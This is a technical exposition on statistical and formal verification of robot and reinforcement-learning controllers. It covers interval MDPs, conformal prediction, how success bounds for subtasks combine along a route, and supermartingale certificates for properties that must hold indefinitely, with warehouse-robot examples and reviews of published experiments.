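With 3,200 samples or more, the drone's worst-case probability of reaching its goal within 64 time steps was at least 0.75 under the model. Badings and colleagues simulated each controller 10,000 times, and the measured success rates were consistently above the computed bounds. They also built a model that treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, and its predictions were well above what the resulting controller achieved. The simulations therefore support the interval method in this case, although the stated confidence applies only to single transitions.

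The drone has six state variables, so a grid of about 25,000 cells allows only a few values for each. A building with two heated rooms has only four state variables, but its finer grid produced 35,722 states and 218 million transitions.

### Uncertain parameters and neural policies

Noise samples don't capture uncertainty about a quantity that is constant but unknown, such as the weight of a parcel. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, require the bound to hold for every value of such a parameter in a given range. Each noise sample then gives a box of possible next states instead of a point. The lower limit on a transition's probability counts only the samples whose box lies entirely inside the target cell, while the upper limit counts all samples whose box touches it.

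Suppose that for 1,000 samples, 870 boxes lie entirely inside the cell and 940 touch it. If each limit is allowed a 0.001 probability of being wrong, the interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.999. Smaller cells or a narrower parameter range would reduce the gap between 870 and 940, and more samples would reduce the rest of the interval's width.

In a simulated test, a drone's mass could be anywhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. The controller designed for the whole range achieved its guaranteed success probability from every starting state. A controller designed for exactly 1 kilogram fell short from 6% of the starting states when the mass was at either end of the range. In the same paper, Badings and colleagues decomposed a model of a five-room building, whose ten state variables were too many for a grid. They analysed each room separately and treated the heat from its neighbours as a disturbance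 of limited size. The largest of these models had 82 million transitions and took 8 minutes. Without the split, even two rooms on the coarsest grid exceeded the computer's memory.

The counting rule with boxes also works for an existing policy. A neural policy picks different actions at different points of a cell, so the possible next states spread out even without noise. A network verifier can bound the actions over the cell, and a box then covers all the states they could lead to. This gives an interval Markov chain for the policy and a lower bound from every cell of the entry region.

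Later work needs less knowledge of the dynamics. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) revisits the sampling approach for reach-avoid tasks with additive noise. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) learns an interval MDP from a black-box simulator and an upper limit on the slope of the dynamics. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which here means that the intervals contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence.

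Without the slope limit, the simulator could behave in any way between two sampled states. Wang and colleagues likewise needed a limit on the disturbances for their sampled reachable sets. Neither limit can come from samples alone. If the robot switches to a slower mode when its battery falls below 15%, the dynamics jump at that point and have no finite slope there, but samples on either side may not reveal the jump.

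*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the approach to richer specifications by using parity automata, which cover all omega-regular properties. One of its two ways of building the model also relies on a slope limit. It enlarges the sets of possible next states, so the model can include transitions that never occurred in the data, with 0 as the lower limit on their probability. This is sounder than assuming that unseen cells have probability 0.

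### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses the scores of past runs to set a limit on the score of the next one. For a temporal specification, a natural score is the margin from signal temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues call robustness. For "stay out of the zone", the margin can be the robot's smallest distance from the zone during the run, negative if the robot enters.

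Suppose the analyst records 199 runs, called calibration runs, and the tenth smallest distance from the zone is 30 centimetres. If the next run is exchangeable with them, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so the probability that it is below the tenth smallest is at most 10/200. The next run therefore keeps at least 30 centimetres from the zone with probability at least 0.95. This argument requires no model of the dynamics and no particular distribution of the distances.

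By the same argument, 99 runs are enough for a probability of 0.99, with the smallest observed distance as the limit. This is a third of the 299 trials needed earlier, but the claim is weaker because the 0.99 is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the analyst might have drawn. In 37% of these sets, the probability that a new run stays above the limit is below 0.99, because 0.99⁹⁹ is about 0.37. To reduce this share to 5%, the analyst again needs 299 runs.

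Analysts can also apply conformal prediction to a forecast the robot relies on, such as the positions of nearby people over the next 50 steps. They score each calibration run by the forecast's largest error at any step, so a single limit covers all 50 steps. If they set a separate limit for each step, each would have to hold with probability 0.999 to guarantee 0.95 overall, which takes at least 999 calibration runs. The single limit needs only 19, though it may be too wide for the early steps.

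### When the policy changes the data

Runs are exchangeable if their joint probability doesn't depend on their order, as with independent runs of the same policy under the same conditions. Successive steps of one run aren't exchangeable because each position depends on the one before, so a log of 10,000 steps from a single delivery counts as one run.

The requirement easily fails when the policy changes because, as Marzari and colleagues stress, a policy shapes the distribution of states the agent encounters. Suppose an analyst calibrates a forecast of people's movements while the robot passes them at one metre. The forecast errors are small, so an engineer lets the robot pass at half a metre. People now step aside more abruptly, and the errors grow. The old error limit was correct for the old policy, but the data that justified the change no longer describe how people move around the robot.

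If a change in behaviour shifts the distribution of runs by at most d in total variation distance, a guarantee of 0.95 falls to 0.95 − d. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. But d is measured over whole runs, so small differences at each step can add up to a large d. It is usually safer to freeze the policy, including any limit it uses as an input, and collect new calibration runs. Adaptive versions of the method instead widen the limit after each miss and narrow it after each success. They control the share of misses over a long series of runs but give no guarantee for any particular delivery.

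### Choosing a method

Trials are often enough if the analyst has only a simulator and the previous subtask always ends in much the same way. If the subtask has to work from every entry state, an interval model or a certificate is more suitable, provided there are few state variables. A bound that comes with a confidence level uses up part of the error permitted for the whole task. The next section shows how to divide the permitted error among the subtasks.

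| Method | What must be known | Horizon covered | Kind of claim | What limits scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | How to start independent runs and judge them | Up to the time limit of a trial | Success probability for the sampled starting distribution, at a confidence level | About 3/ε trials to exclude a failure probability of ε |
| Interval MDP | Noise samples, and either the rest of the dynamics or a limit on their slope | Finite or infinite, but small errors accumulate | Lower bound from every cell, at a confidence level for the whole model | Cells grow exponentially with the number of state variables |
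| Conformal prediction | A score, and past runs that are exchangeable with the next | The length of the calibration runs | Limit on the score of one new run, with a probability averaged over calibration sets | New calibration runs after every change of policy |
| Certificate | A formula for the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances | Finite or infinite | Proved lower bound from every entry state, with no confidence level | Finding the function, and a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables |

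## Combining the subtask bounds into a bound for the whole task

Suppose the analyst has shown that each of the warehouse robot's subtasks (Fetch, Deliver, Recharge and Deliver from charger) succeeds with probability at least 0.99. If the battery is at 40% or more at the shelf, a delivery consists of two subtasks and succeeds with probability at least 0.99², or 0.980. If the robot has to recharge, the delivery consists of three subtasks and the bound is 0.99³, or 0.970. The robot doesn't control its battery level, so the guarantee for any delivery is the lower bound, 0.970. If the analyst can also show that at most one trip in ten reaches the shelf with a low battery, the guarantee rises to 0.979.

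### Why the bounds multiply

The subtask bounds can be multiplied because each one holds from every entry state. Multiplying probabilities usually requires independent events, which successive subtasks are not. For example, a robot that swerved on its way to the shelf may stop at an awkward angle, which makes the delivery harder, but the bound for the delivery still holds from that angle.

Suppose the first j subtasks have succeeded. The robot is then somewhere in the entry region of the next one. Let α(s) be the probability that it is in state s, given everything that has happened so far, and σ(s) the probability that the next subtask succeeds from s. Then

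P(first j + 1 succeed) = P(first j succeed) · Σ α(s) · σ(s).

Each σ(s) is at least p, the bound for the next subtask. The weights α(s) add up to 1, so the sum is also at least p. Repeating this step along the sequence gives

P(all k succeed) ≥ p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k.

The earlier subtasks affect the later ones only through the weights α(s), and the argument works for any weights. Žikelić et al. and Neary et al. both prove their composition theorems by this kind of induction.

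The argument fails if something outside the state affects several subtasks. Suppose half the parcels are heavy. The robot always picks up heavy parcels but drops 10% of them on the way to the dock. It fails to pick up 10% of light parcels but never drops the ones it picks up. In trials with mixed parcels, Fetch and Deliver each succeed 95% of the time. The product, 0.9025, is higher than the true probability of delivery, which is 0.90 because the robot fails to deliver 10% of parcels of either weight. If the state includes the weight, the bounds that hold in every state are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, is a valid lower bound.

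An analyst who has only the averages can add the failure probabilities instead. This gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90 on the probability of success. The bound holds however the failures depend on each other, as long as the trials use the same mix of parcels as the warehouse. When failures are rare, it is only slightly lower than the product of the success probabilities. For ten subtasks that each fail with probability 0.005, adding the failure probabilities gives 0.950 and multiplying the success probabilities gives 0.951.

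### What a long chain costs

To guarantee a success probability of 0.95 over ten subtasks in sequence, each subtask needs a bound of 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.9949. Bounds of 0.99 per subtask would guarantee only 0.904 for the whole task, and bounds of 0.95 would guarantee only 0.599. The permitted failure probability per subtask is roughly the permitted total divided by the number of subtasks, so each subtask in a chain of 100 needs a bound of about 0.9995.

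Splitting a task therefore makes each proof shorter but more demanding. A single reach-avoid certificate for a success probability of 0.95 has to rise from 1 in the entry region to 20 in the unsafe region. With ten subtasks, each certificate has to rise from 1 to about 195.

The requirements don't have to be equal. If the lower bound on the robot's probability of passing a narrow aisle can't be raised above 0.97, the other nine subtasks need bounds of about 0.9977 each for the whole task to reach 0.95. If the aisle's bound is below 0.95, no improvement to the other subtasks is enough, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor.

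The product also shrinks with every repetition. If the bound for one delivery is 0.95, the bound for 100 deliveries in a row is only 0.006, and the bound for deliveries without end is 0. Requirements to repeat a task without end need the different kind of argument described in the next section.

### Certifying a route through nine rooms

The CLAPS algorithm (Compositional Learning for Probabilistic Specifications), which Žikelić and colleagues published in 2023, trains policies, certifies them and combines the bounds in one process. Its input is a SpectRL specification, a required probability p and a description of the dynamics. It first turns the specification into an abstract graph and then proceeds as follows.

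1. It puts the vertices in an order in which every edge leads forwards. This is possible because the graph has no cycles.
2. It gives the start vertex the value 1.
3. At each later vertex, it looks at the incoming edges and ignores those that come from a vertex with a value below p.
4. For each remaining edge, it trains a policy with a certificate and searches for the highest success probability it can certify.
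5. It multiplies each edge's probability by the value of the vertex the edge comes from. The largest product becomes the value of the new vertex.
6. If the final vertex has a value of at least p, the algorithm returns the policies along the best path. Otherwise it reports failure.

Step 3 saves work without losing any solutions, because further multiplication can't raise a value that is already below p. Step 5 takes the largest product, which is valid only where the agent, rather than its battery level, determines the route.

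The test environment, Stochastic Nine Rooms, is the square of nine rooms from the section on certificates, where the search failed for a single policy. The agent must get from the room at (0, 0) to the room at (2, 2) without touching a wall, and a random disturbance affects every step. CLAPS found a route of three edges:

| From | To | Certified success probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 72.3% |
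| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 61.5% |
| (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 74.5% |

Their product is 0.331, which the paper gives as 33.0%. If the requirement had been 0.5, the algorithm would have stopped before training the last edge, because the value at (2, 1) is only 0.445.

On other edges, splitting the task weakened the bound. For example, the algorithm certified a direct policy from (0, 0) to (2, 0) at 57.7%. When the route was split at (1, 0), it certified the two halves at 75.1% and 71.4%, which multiply to only 53.6%. Splitting helps if it lets the search succeed at all or makes the individual bounds much tighter, and here it did neither.

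The 33.0% bound means that, from every position in the start region and under the stated dynamics and noise, the composed policy has at least a 33.0% chance of reaching the target without touching a wall. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1, and the simulated runs suggest that it is near the top of that range. If each edge succeeded with probability 0.98, the whole route would succeed with probability 0.94, and the gap between 0.94 and 0.33 would come entirely from loose certificates. The bound gets looser as the chain gets longer. For example, ten edges certified at 0.7 each would give a bound of 0.03, however good the policies were.

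The experiment shows that splitting the task made a certificate possible. It doesn't establish that the composed policy is more reliable than the single one, because the search produced no bound for the single policy, which might still succeed in well over 33% of runs.

Later certificates are much tighter. In 2024, Badings and colleagues certified a bound of 0.999999 for systems with two state variables, like Nine Rooms. If each subtask in a chain of 1,000 had that bound, the bound for the whole chain would still be 0.999.

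### From a required probability back to the subtasks

An engineer often starts with a required probability of completing the whole task, before any policies exist. For this case, Neary and colleagues use a high-level model, an MDP in which some probabilities are unknown. Its states are groups of environment states from which the same subtasks can start. In their labyrinth, these are mostly the places where one room's subtask ends and the next begins. Each subtask c is an action that leads to the state containing its exit region with unknown probability p_c, and otherwise to a failure state that the agent never leaves.

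Apart from composability, the theorem's main condition is that each subtask must succeed with probability at least p_c from every entry state. Under these conditions, for any plan that picks the next subtask based on the current high-level state, the probability of completing the real task is at least the probability that the plan reaches the goal in the high-level model.

The proof lists every sequence of subtasks that reaches the goal in the model. For each sequence, the product rule shows that the real runs that carry out those subtasks in that order are at least as likely as the sequence is in the model. No run belongs to two sequences, so the probabilities can be added. The theorem thus also covers plans that choose between routes at random. The bound can be pessimistic because failure is final in the model. A robot that reaches the door one step after its time limit counts as failed,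 although in practice it could carry on.

To turn a required 0.95 into requirements on the subtasks, a program searches for the smallest values of p_c, measured by their sum, for which some plan still reaches the goal with probability 0.95. Let x(s, c) be the expected number of times that the agent starts subtask c in high-level state s. For every state except the goal and the failure state, departures must equal arrivals:

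Σ x(s, c) = 1 if s is the start (otherwise 0) + Σ x(s′, c′) · p_c′,

where the sum on the right covers the subtasks c′ that lead from some state s′ to s. The expected number of arrivals at the goal must be at least 0.95. The problem is harder than ordinary planning because the unknown counts x are multiplied by the unknown probabilities p_c, but general-purpose optimisation software can solve it for a model of this size.

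Training then alternates with planning. After each round of training, the program estimates the subtask's success rate and solves the problem again, this time for the requirements closest to what the policies already achieve. Once a subtask has used up its training budget, the plan can't require a success rate higher than the estimated one.

The labyrinth has twelve subtasks, and the task is to get from the top left corner to the bottom left without touching lava. The simplest version is a grid with 1,600 states, where each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by another. The program first chose a route straight down, through the rooms with lava, because it needed only four subtasks. After 600,000 training steps, the requirements were 1.00 (after rounding) for two of these subtasks and 0.97 for the other two. This fits the product rule, since two equal requirements with a product of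 0.95 would each be √0.95, or about 0.975.

The subtask for one of the lava rooms succeeded only 88% of the time after using its full budget of 500,000 steps, so no route through that room could reach 0.95. The program switched to a longer route around the lava with five subtasks, each with a requirement of 0.99, and trained those until the estimate for the whole task exceeded 0.95. The detour shows a weakness in minimising the sum of the requirements, which is smallest for routes with few subtasks, even if one of them is very hard.

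Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies whose only input was a camera image of their surroundings. The success rate on the lava subtask then reached 94%, which gave a prediction of 0.91 for the whole route, and the program again chose the detour. In a third version, the agent rolls a ball through a labyrinth, and the ball's position and speed are continuous. The composed policy met the requirement after 450,000 training steps, whereas a single policy for the whole task still hadn't after 13 million. Neary and colleagues point out that the composed policy had an advantage, because only it was given the entry and exit regions.

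In these tests the model's predictions closely matched the measured success rates, but the 0.95 is an estimate, not a proved bound. The program estimated each subtask's success rate from 300 runs started in random entry states and used that estimate as p_c, whereas the theorem needs a lower bound that holds from every entry state. If each of five subtasks succeeds in 297 of 300 runs, for example, the product of the estimated rates is 0.951. For 95% confidence in the overall bound, each subtask's bound can have a 1% chance of being wrong. Each lower bound is then 0.967, and their product is 0.845. These bounds still apply only to the average success rate over each entry region, not to every entry state.

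### Rooms with learned models

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) deals with environments too complicated for certificates, such as rooms full of moving opponents that the agent can access only through a simulator. The engineer supplies a map, a graph of rooms and the doors between them. For each room and each exit, a learning algorithm trains a policy to leave through that exit without entering a bad state.

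The algorithm trains the policies together with a latent model, a small finite MDP that approximates the real room. A neural network assigns each real state to one of the latent states, and the policy picks its action from the latent state alone. Because the latent model is small, a program can compute the policy's success in it exactly.

Another program then finds the best plan over the map by solving a further MDP, whose states record which room the agent has entered and through which door, and whose actions are the exits. The probability of moving on is the policy's average probability of success from that door, not its worst case. This avoids much of the pessimism of bounds that hold for every state, but it assumes that the door determines the distribution of entry states. In the experiments, opponents can move between rooms, so one that chases the agent through a door may make the next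 room harder than the model predicts.

This method discounts its values, so a success after n steps counts as γⁿ, where γ is 0.99 in the experiments. Discounted values multiply correctly along a route. For example, if two rooms take three steps each, the value for both is γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶. But like the scores of geometric LTL, these values depend on speed as well as reliability, so they are not success probabilities.

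The guarantee depends on how well the latent model predicts the real room. At each step, the real room and the latent model each give a probability distribution over the next latent state. The transition loss L is the total variation distance between these two distributions, averaged over the states that the policy visits in the long run. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

|real value − latent value| ≤ L · N / (1 − γ),

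where N is the average number of steps in an episode. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 100 steps, L must be at most 0.00001 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. The losses reported for the eight policies in the experiments are between 0.32 and 0.78. Even with N = 1, a loss of 0.32 would allow a gap of 32, and since values are always between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees nothing here.

Part of the trouble is that the paper estimates L as 1 minus the average probability that the latent model gave to the transitions that occurred. On average, this estimate is never too low, but in a random environment it can be much too high. If an opponent goes left or right with equal probability and the latent model predicts exactly that, L is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. So the latent models' true losses may well be lower than the reported ones, but the method can't certify that.

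The bounds for single rooms also have to carry over to the whole map. During training an episode can start anywhere in a room, while in operation the agent always enters through a door, so it may spend its time in states where the latent model is less accurate. A further theorem covers this case if training visits every state that can occur in operation, but its bound includes a constant that the paper doesn't compute. An earlier version of the work, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), estimated how often the agent would use each entrance by running a planner that chooses exits at random.

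The 2025 experiments used a grid world and the video game Doom. In each, the agent used the same four policies, one per direction, in every room. Delgrange and colleagues kept these policies and the latent models unchanged as they added rooms and opponents. The last two columns show discounted values, which should agree if the latent model is accurate.

| Environment | Rooms | Lives | Opponents | Measured success rate | Predicted value | Measured value |
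|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid | 9 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid | 25 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 25 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 49 | 7 | 47 | 2.7% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In Doom the predictions are within 0.02 of the measured values, which is impressive for policies that receive images. In the grid they are too high by a factor of about 2 in the best case and over 40 in most others. The paper calls the grid predictions consistent because they lie between the measured value and the measured success rate, but that range is very wide. In the second row, the measured value corresponds to journeys of about 420 steps, while the predicted value is possible only for journeys of about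 80 steps or fewer. Journeys in the latent model are apparently much shorter than the agent's real ones.

The composed controllers solved tasks that ordinary methods could not. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm struggled to learn the nine-room grid as a single task, even with extra rewards to guide it. For verification, however, the Doom result is evidence from testing, and someone who needs a guaranteed success probability would have to get it from trials.

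### The price of divided confidence

If the analyst uses trials, splitting the task means that each subtask needs a higher success bound than the whole task does. Each bound also needs a higher confidence level, because the combined bound can be wrong if any one of them is. If ten bounds each have 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten are correct might be only 50%. To have 95% confidence in all ten, the analyst can allow each a 0.5% chance of error.

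The formula for failure-free trials from the previous section then gives the cost of showing 0.95 for the whole task with 95% confidence.

| Subtasks | Success bound for each | Permitted error for each | Failure-free trials of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the full task) | 0.95 | 5% | 59 |
| 3 | 0.9830 | 1.67% | 240 |
| 10 | 0.9949 | 0.5% | 1,033 |
| 30 | 0.9983 | 0.17% | 3,742 |

Ten subtasks require 10,330 trials in total. If each trial takes a tenth as long as a run of the full task, the trials take as long as 1,033 full runs, over 17 times as long as testing the task as a whole. The stricter success bound accounts for a factor of 10, and the stricter confidence level for a factor of about 1.8.

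Good policies rarely pass a subtask test that allows no failures. If every subtask has a true success probability of 0.999, the full task succeeds with probability 0.990, and 59 full runs all succeed 55% of the time. In 10,330 subtask trials, the same policies would fail about ten times. A realistic test has to allow some failures, so it needs even more trials.

Most of this cost comes from wanting ten separate bounds. If the analyst needs only the bound for the whole task, 59 trials of each subtask are enough, provided that all 590 succeed. The probability of that is

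p₁⁵⁹ · p₂⁵⁹ · … · p₁₀⁵⁹ = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p₁₀)⁵⁹,

and if the product of the ten success probabilities is below 0.95, this is below 5%. The analyst can therefore reject that possibility with 95% confidence. But the data then say much less about each subtask. On its own, a subtask with 59 successes in 59 trials has a bound of only 0.95, which is no use for building a different chain of ten.

Both calculations assume that the trials start from suitable states. In a full run, each subtask starts where the previous one ended, but in separate trials the analyst picks the starting states. The product is then a valid bound only if success is no more likely from those states than from the states the robot reaches in a full run. The analyst can record where the previous subtask ends and start the trials there, but the results then apply only to that sequence of subtasks and those policies.

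Certificates reduce the number of trials needed because they use up none of the permitted error. Suppose eight of the ten subtasks have certificates for 0.999 each, and the other two involve people, so there is no formula for their dynamics. The eight together have a bound of 0.992, so each of the other two needs a bound of 0.979. With a permitted error of 2.5% for each, that takes 171 failure-free trials per subtask instead of 1,033.

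### When splitting still pays

If the task is fixed and full runs are easy to carry out, 59 full runs are a better test than splitting the task. They don't require entry regions or composability, and they include every hand-over as it happens. Splitting the task is worthwhile if the analyst needs something that full runs can't provide.

Subtask bounds have the clearest advantage when they are reused. Once ten subtasks have bounds of 0.9949 that hold together with 95% confidence, every task that uses at most ten of them in a valid order has a bound of 0.95, including tasks nobody had planned at the time of the trials. With full runs, each new task needs its own test. For 95% confidence in ten different tasks at once, each task needs 104 failure-free runs. The total of 1,040 runs is about as much testing as the subtasks need. From the eleventh task on, the subtask bounds require less testing.

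Neary and colleagues demonstrated this kind of reuse in 2023 with four labyrinths made from the same six rooms. The first took 150,000 training steps, the second 100,000 and the third 350,000. For the fourth, the program assembled a route from four existing policies and predicted, without any training or testing there, that it would meet the required 0.95. The prediction depended on the rooms being identical to those where the policies were trained, which is easy to ensure in a simulator but would need checking in a real building.

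Full runs are sometimes too slow or dangerous, or miss important situations. If the robot's task is an eight-hour shift, 59 runs take almost 20 days of continuous operation. If the battery is low on one trip in ten, 59 deliveries include only about six trips to the charger. Six successes give a lower bound of just 0.61 for the charging branch. The bound for deliveries overall holds only while low batteries stay as rare as they were in the test. As the battery ages, the robot will recharge more often, and the analyst will need a separate bound for the charging branch.

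Separate trials also make it easier to find the weakest subtask. If one of ten subtasks fails once in 50 attempts, 59 full runs will contain about one such failure, which could easily be due to chance. In 1,033 trials of that subtask, it will fail about 20 times. The engineers can then retrain that policy and repeat only its trials. The every-state bounds for the other nine remain valid as long as the entry and exit regions stay the same. If the engineers had tested with full runs instead, they would have to repeat all of them.

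## Verifying requirements that must hold again and again without end

Suppose a robot patrols the warehouse in laps, and on each lap it has a 0.001 probability of an unrecoverable failure, such as falling off the loading platform. It completes 1,000 laps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and 10,000 laps with probability of about 0.00005. The probability that it patrols for ever is 0. A safer robot, with a failure probability of one in a million per lap, would last a million laps on average, but it would still fail eventually with probability 1.

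The answer is different if the robot can recover. Suppose another vehicle occupies the dock half the time, and whenever it does, the robot drives round the block and tries again. The probability that the first n attempts all fail is 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 0, so the robot makes its next delivery with probability 1. The same is true of every later delivery. If each event in an infinite sequence has probability 1, the probability that they all happen is also 1, so the robot satisfies GF dock (being at the dock infinitely often) with probability 1. The product rule from the previous section would give 0, because under that rule a single missed attempt ends the task.

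Even a small chance of unrecoverable failure undoes this. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, fails recoverably with probability 0.499 and fails for good with probability 0.001, the robot makes its next delivery with probability 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998. The probability that it makes 500 deliveries is 0.37, and the probability that it keeps making deliveries forever is 0.

A deadline can make a recoverable failure unrecoverable. If the requirement is "every delivery takes at most ten attempts", a single delivery whose first ten attempts fail violates it permanently. The probability of this is about 0.001 per delivery, so the robot meets the requirement for 1,000 deliveries with probability 0.38 and forever with probability 0.

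The probability of never failing is above 0 only if the failure probabilities of successive laps have a finite sum. If they started at 0.001 and halved with each lap, they would add up to 0.002, and the robot would patrol forever with probability at least 0.998. With a fixed policy in an unchanging environment, a finite sum requires runs that move into states where failure is impossible or keeps getting less likely.

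### Finite models and the states where a run settles

A run of a finite Markov chain eventually settles in a group of states that it never leaves, called a bottom strongly connected component. The satisfaction probability is the probability of reaching a component that meets the requirement. A model checker finds these components from the graph of possible transitions.

Suppose the robot starts at the loading bay and must cross a ramp to reach the main floor. On the ramp it tips over with probability 0.02, and nobody rights it. On the main floor it moves between the shelf, the charger and the dock, and can recover from every failure. The chain has two such groups, the tipped-over state and the main floor. GF dock holds only on the main floor, so its probability is 0.98.

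The result stays at 0.98 whether a delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 or 0.05, although deliveries take longer at the lower rate. But if the model includes a transition with probability 10⁻⁹ from the main floor back to the ramp, the robot will eventually tip over with probability 1, and the result drops to 0. The result depends on which transition probabilities are exactly 0, and the next section explains why data cannot establish which ones are.

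If the policy isn't fixed yet, the analyst can use the end components of the MDP to compute the highest probability with which any policy can meet the requirement. An end component is a set of states, each with a choice of permitted actions. These actions never lead out of the set, and they can take the agent from any state in it to any other. Under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. A program therefore finds the end components in which the agent can meet the requirement, and computes the highest probability of reaching one.

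On the main floor, the action "stay at the charger" makes the charger an end component by itself, and the robot never delivers there. The whole floor is also an end component. The best policy satisfies GF dock with probability 0.98, while a trained policy that has learned to wait at the charger satisfies it with probability 0. The engineer can tell from these two probabilities that the fault lies in the policy, not the building.

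None of this applies to models with continuous positions or unbounded counts. For example, if orders arrive faster than the robot can deliver them, the queue may grow for ever, and the run may never settle in any finite group of states.

### Streett supermartingales

For such models, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, introduced the first certificate that applies to all omega-regular properties. It works with the pairs (A, B) of a Streett condition, where a run must visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. The certificate for one pair, called a Streett supermartingale, consists of a set of states I, a function V on I that is never negative, and two positive numbers ε and M. It must meet these conditions:

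- The run starts in I, and no step leads out of I.
- In states of A outside B, V falls by at least ε on average.
- In states of B, V may rise, but by at most M on average.
- In all other states of I, V does not rise on average.

If every pair has such a certificate, the run satisfies the whole Streett condition with probability 1. Abate and colleagues derive this from a convergence theorem by Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund, but a shorter argument works for a Markov chain. On average, V never rises before the run reaches B, and it falls by ε at each visit to A. Since V cannot fall below 0, a run from state x makes at most V(x)/ε visits to A on average before it next reaches B. The number of such visits is therefore finite with probability 1. The same argument applies after each visit to B, so the run either visits B infinitely often or visits A only finitely often. This argument doesn't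 use the limit M, which later versions of the definition drop.

We can apply this to the recharging rule, whose automaton has the states *clear* and *owed* and must be in *clear* infinitely often. In the Streett pair for this rule, A contains all states and B contains those where the automaton is in *clear*. Suppose that in *owed* the robot moves one cell closer to the charger with probability 0.7 and one cell away with probability 0.3, and that it is never more than 50 cells away. Let V be 0 in *clear*, and the distance to the charger plus 1 in *owed*. In *owed*, V falls by at least 0.4 on average, and when a low battery moves the automaton out of *clear*, V rises by at most 51. The conditions therefore hold with ε = 0.4 and M = 51, so with probability 1 the robot returns to the charger every time it has to. The certificate also bounds the average wait for a return at 51/0.4, or about 128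 steps.

Earlier certificates could prove that a run visits B infinitely often, or that it visits A only finitely often, but not that at least one of the two happens. In an example from the paper, a process starts at 0 and then, with equal probability, either counts up through the positive integers or moves down through the odd negative ones. The requirement is that the number is even infinitely often or eventually always negative. Each condition holds with probability 0.5, so neither can be proved to hold with probability 1. But the function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones is a Streett supermartingale for the whole requirement.

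Abate and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for V, I and a controller at the same time. It gives each a template with unknown coefficients and passes the conditions to a constraint solver. They tested it on 11 small problems, mostly random walks and the temperature of a room, and each took less than 30 seconds. In one, the outside temperature was 280 kelvins and the room had to come within 3 kelvins of 295 and stay there. The program found a controller and its proof in 4 seconds. A harder temperature requirement took 29 seconds, but only 5 when the researchers supplied the set I and built a safety override into the controller.

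This method can in principle find a certificate that fits the template, if one exists. However, the controllers in these tests were simple formulas with a few coefficients. A neural policy would need the kind of learner and verifier described in the section on certificates.

### Probabilities below 1

Streett supermartingales apply only to requirements that hold with probability 1. They cannot prove the 0.98 in the ramp example, because the proof would need the set *I* to contain the starting state and exclude the tipped-over one, and the robot can move from the first to the second.

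Henzinger and colleagues removed this restriction in 2025 with a certificate made of two functions. The safety function is at most some negative number η at the start and at least 0 wherever the automaton can no longer accept the run. As long as it is at or below 0, it falls by at least ε on average at each step, and its possible changes lie within an interval of length M. The probability that it ever reaches 0 is then at most

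exp(8ηε/M²).

The liveness function resembles a Streett supermartingale. While the safety function is negative, the liveness function falls on average except at accepting states, where it may rise. With probability 1, the run therefore either visits accepting states infinitely often or leaves the safe region. The requirement holds with probability at least 1 − exp(8ηε/M²).

The paper's running example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and at each step adds a random number between −2 and 1. If it passes 100, it stays where it is. The requirement is that the walk returns to 0 or below infinitely often. With x − 100 as the safety function, η is −97, ε is 0.5 and M is 3. The probability of getting stuck is at most exp(−43), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

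This walk can drift left without limit, so the safety function can keep falling. For a robot in a closed building, a polynomial in its position and battery level has a lowest value, so the polynomial cannot keep falling by a fixed amount on average at every step. Under the conditions as printed, no polynomial certificate of this kind can prove a probability above 0 for such a robot, even if the true probability is 1. The prototype's tests were also random walks.

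The certificate uses an automaton that may leave some choices open, such as when to start requiring that the robot never leave the charger again. The analyst has to settle these choices with a rule that depends only on the present state, not on how the run will continue. A bad rule can make the bound too low but never too high. For instance, if the rule postpones the start forever, the bound for FG charger is 0 even for a robot that never leaves the charger.

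### The lending casino

If one of these certificates exists, the requirement holds, but the requirement can also hold without one. Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy, in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), illustrate this with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each coin toss. The coin is fair while the gambler has 0 dollars or more, but in debt the gambler wins with a lower probability, say 0.45. There is no limit to the gambler's wealth, the debt or the length of the game. The casino wants to know whether the gambler will eventually fall into debt and stay there forever.

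The gambler falls into debt with probability 1, because a walk with a fair coin eventually reaches every integer. From a debt of 1 dollar, the gambler becomes solvent again with probability 0.45/0.55 = 9/11, or about 0.82. On average, the gambler becomes solvent again 4.5 times before staying in debt forever.

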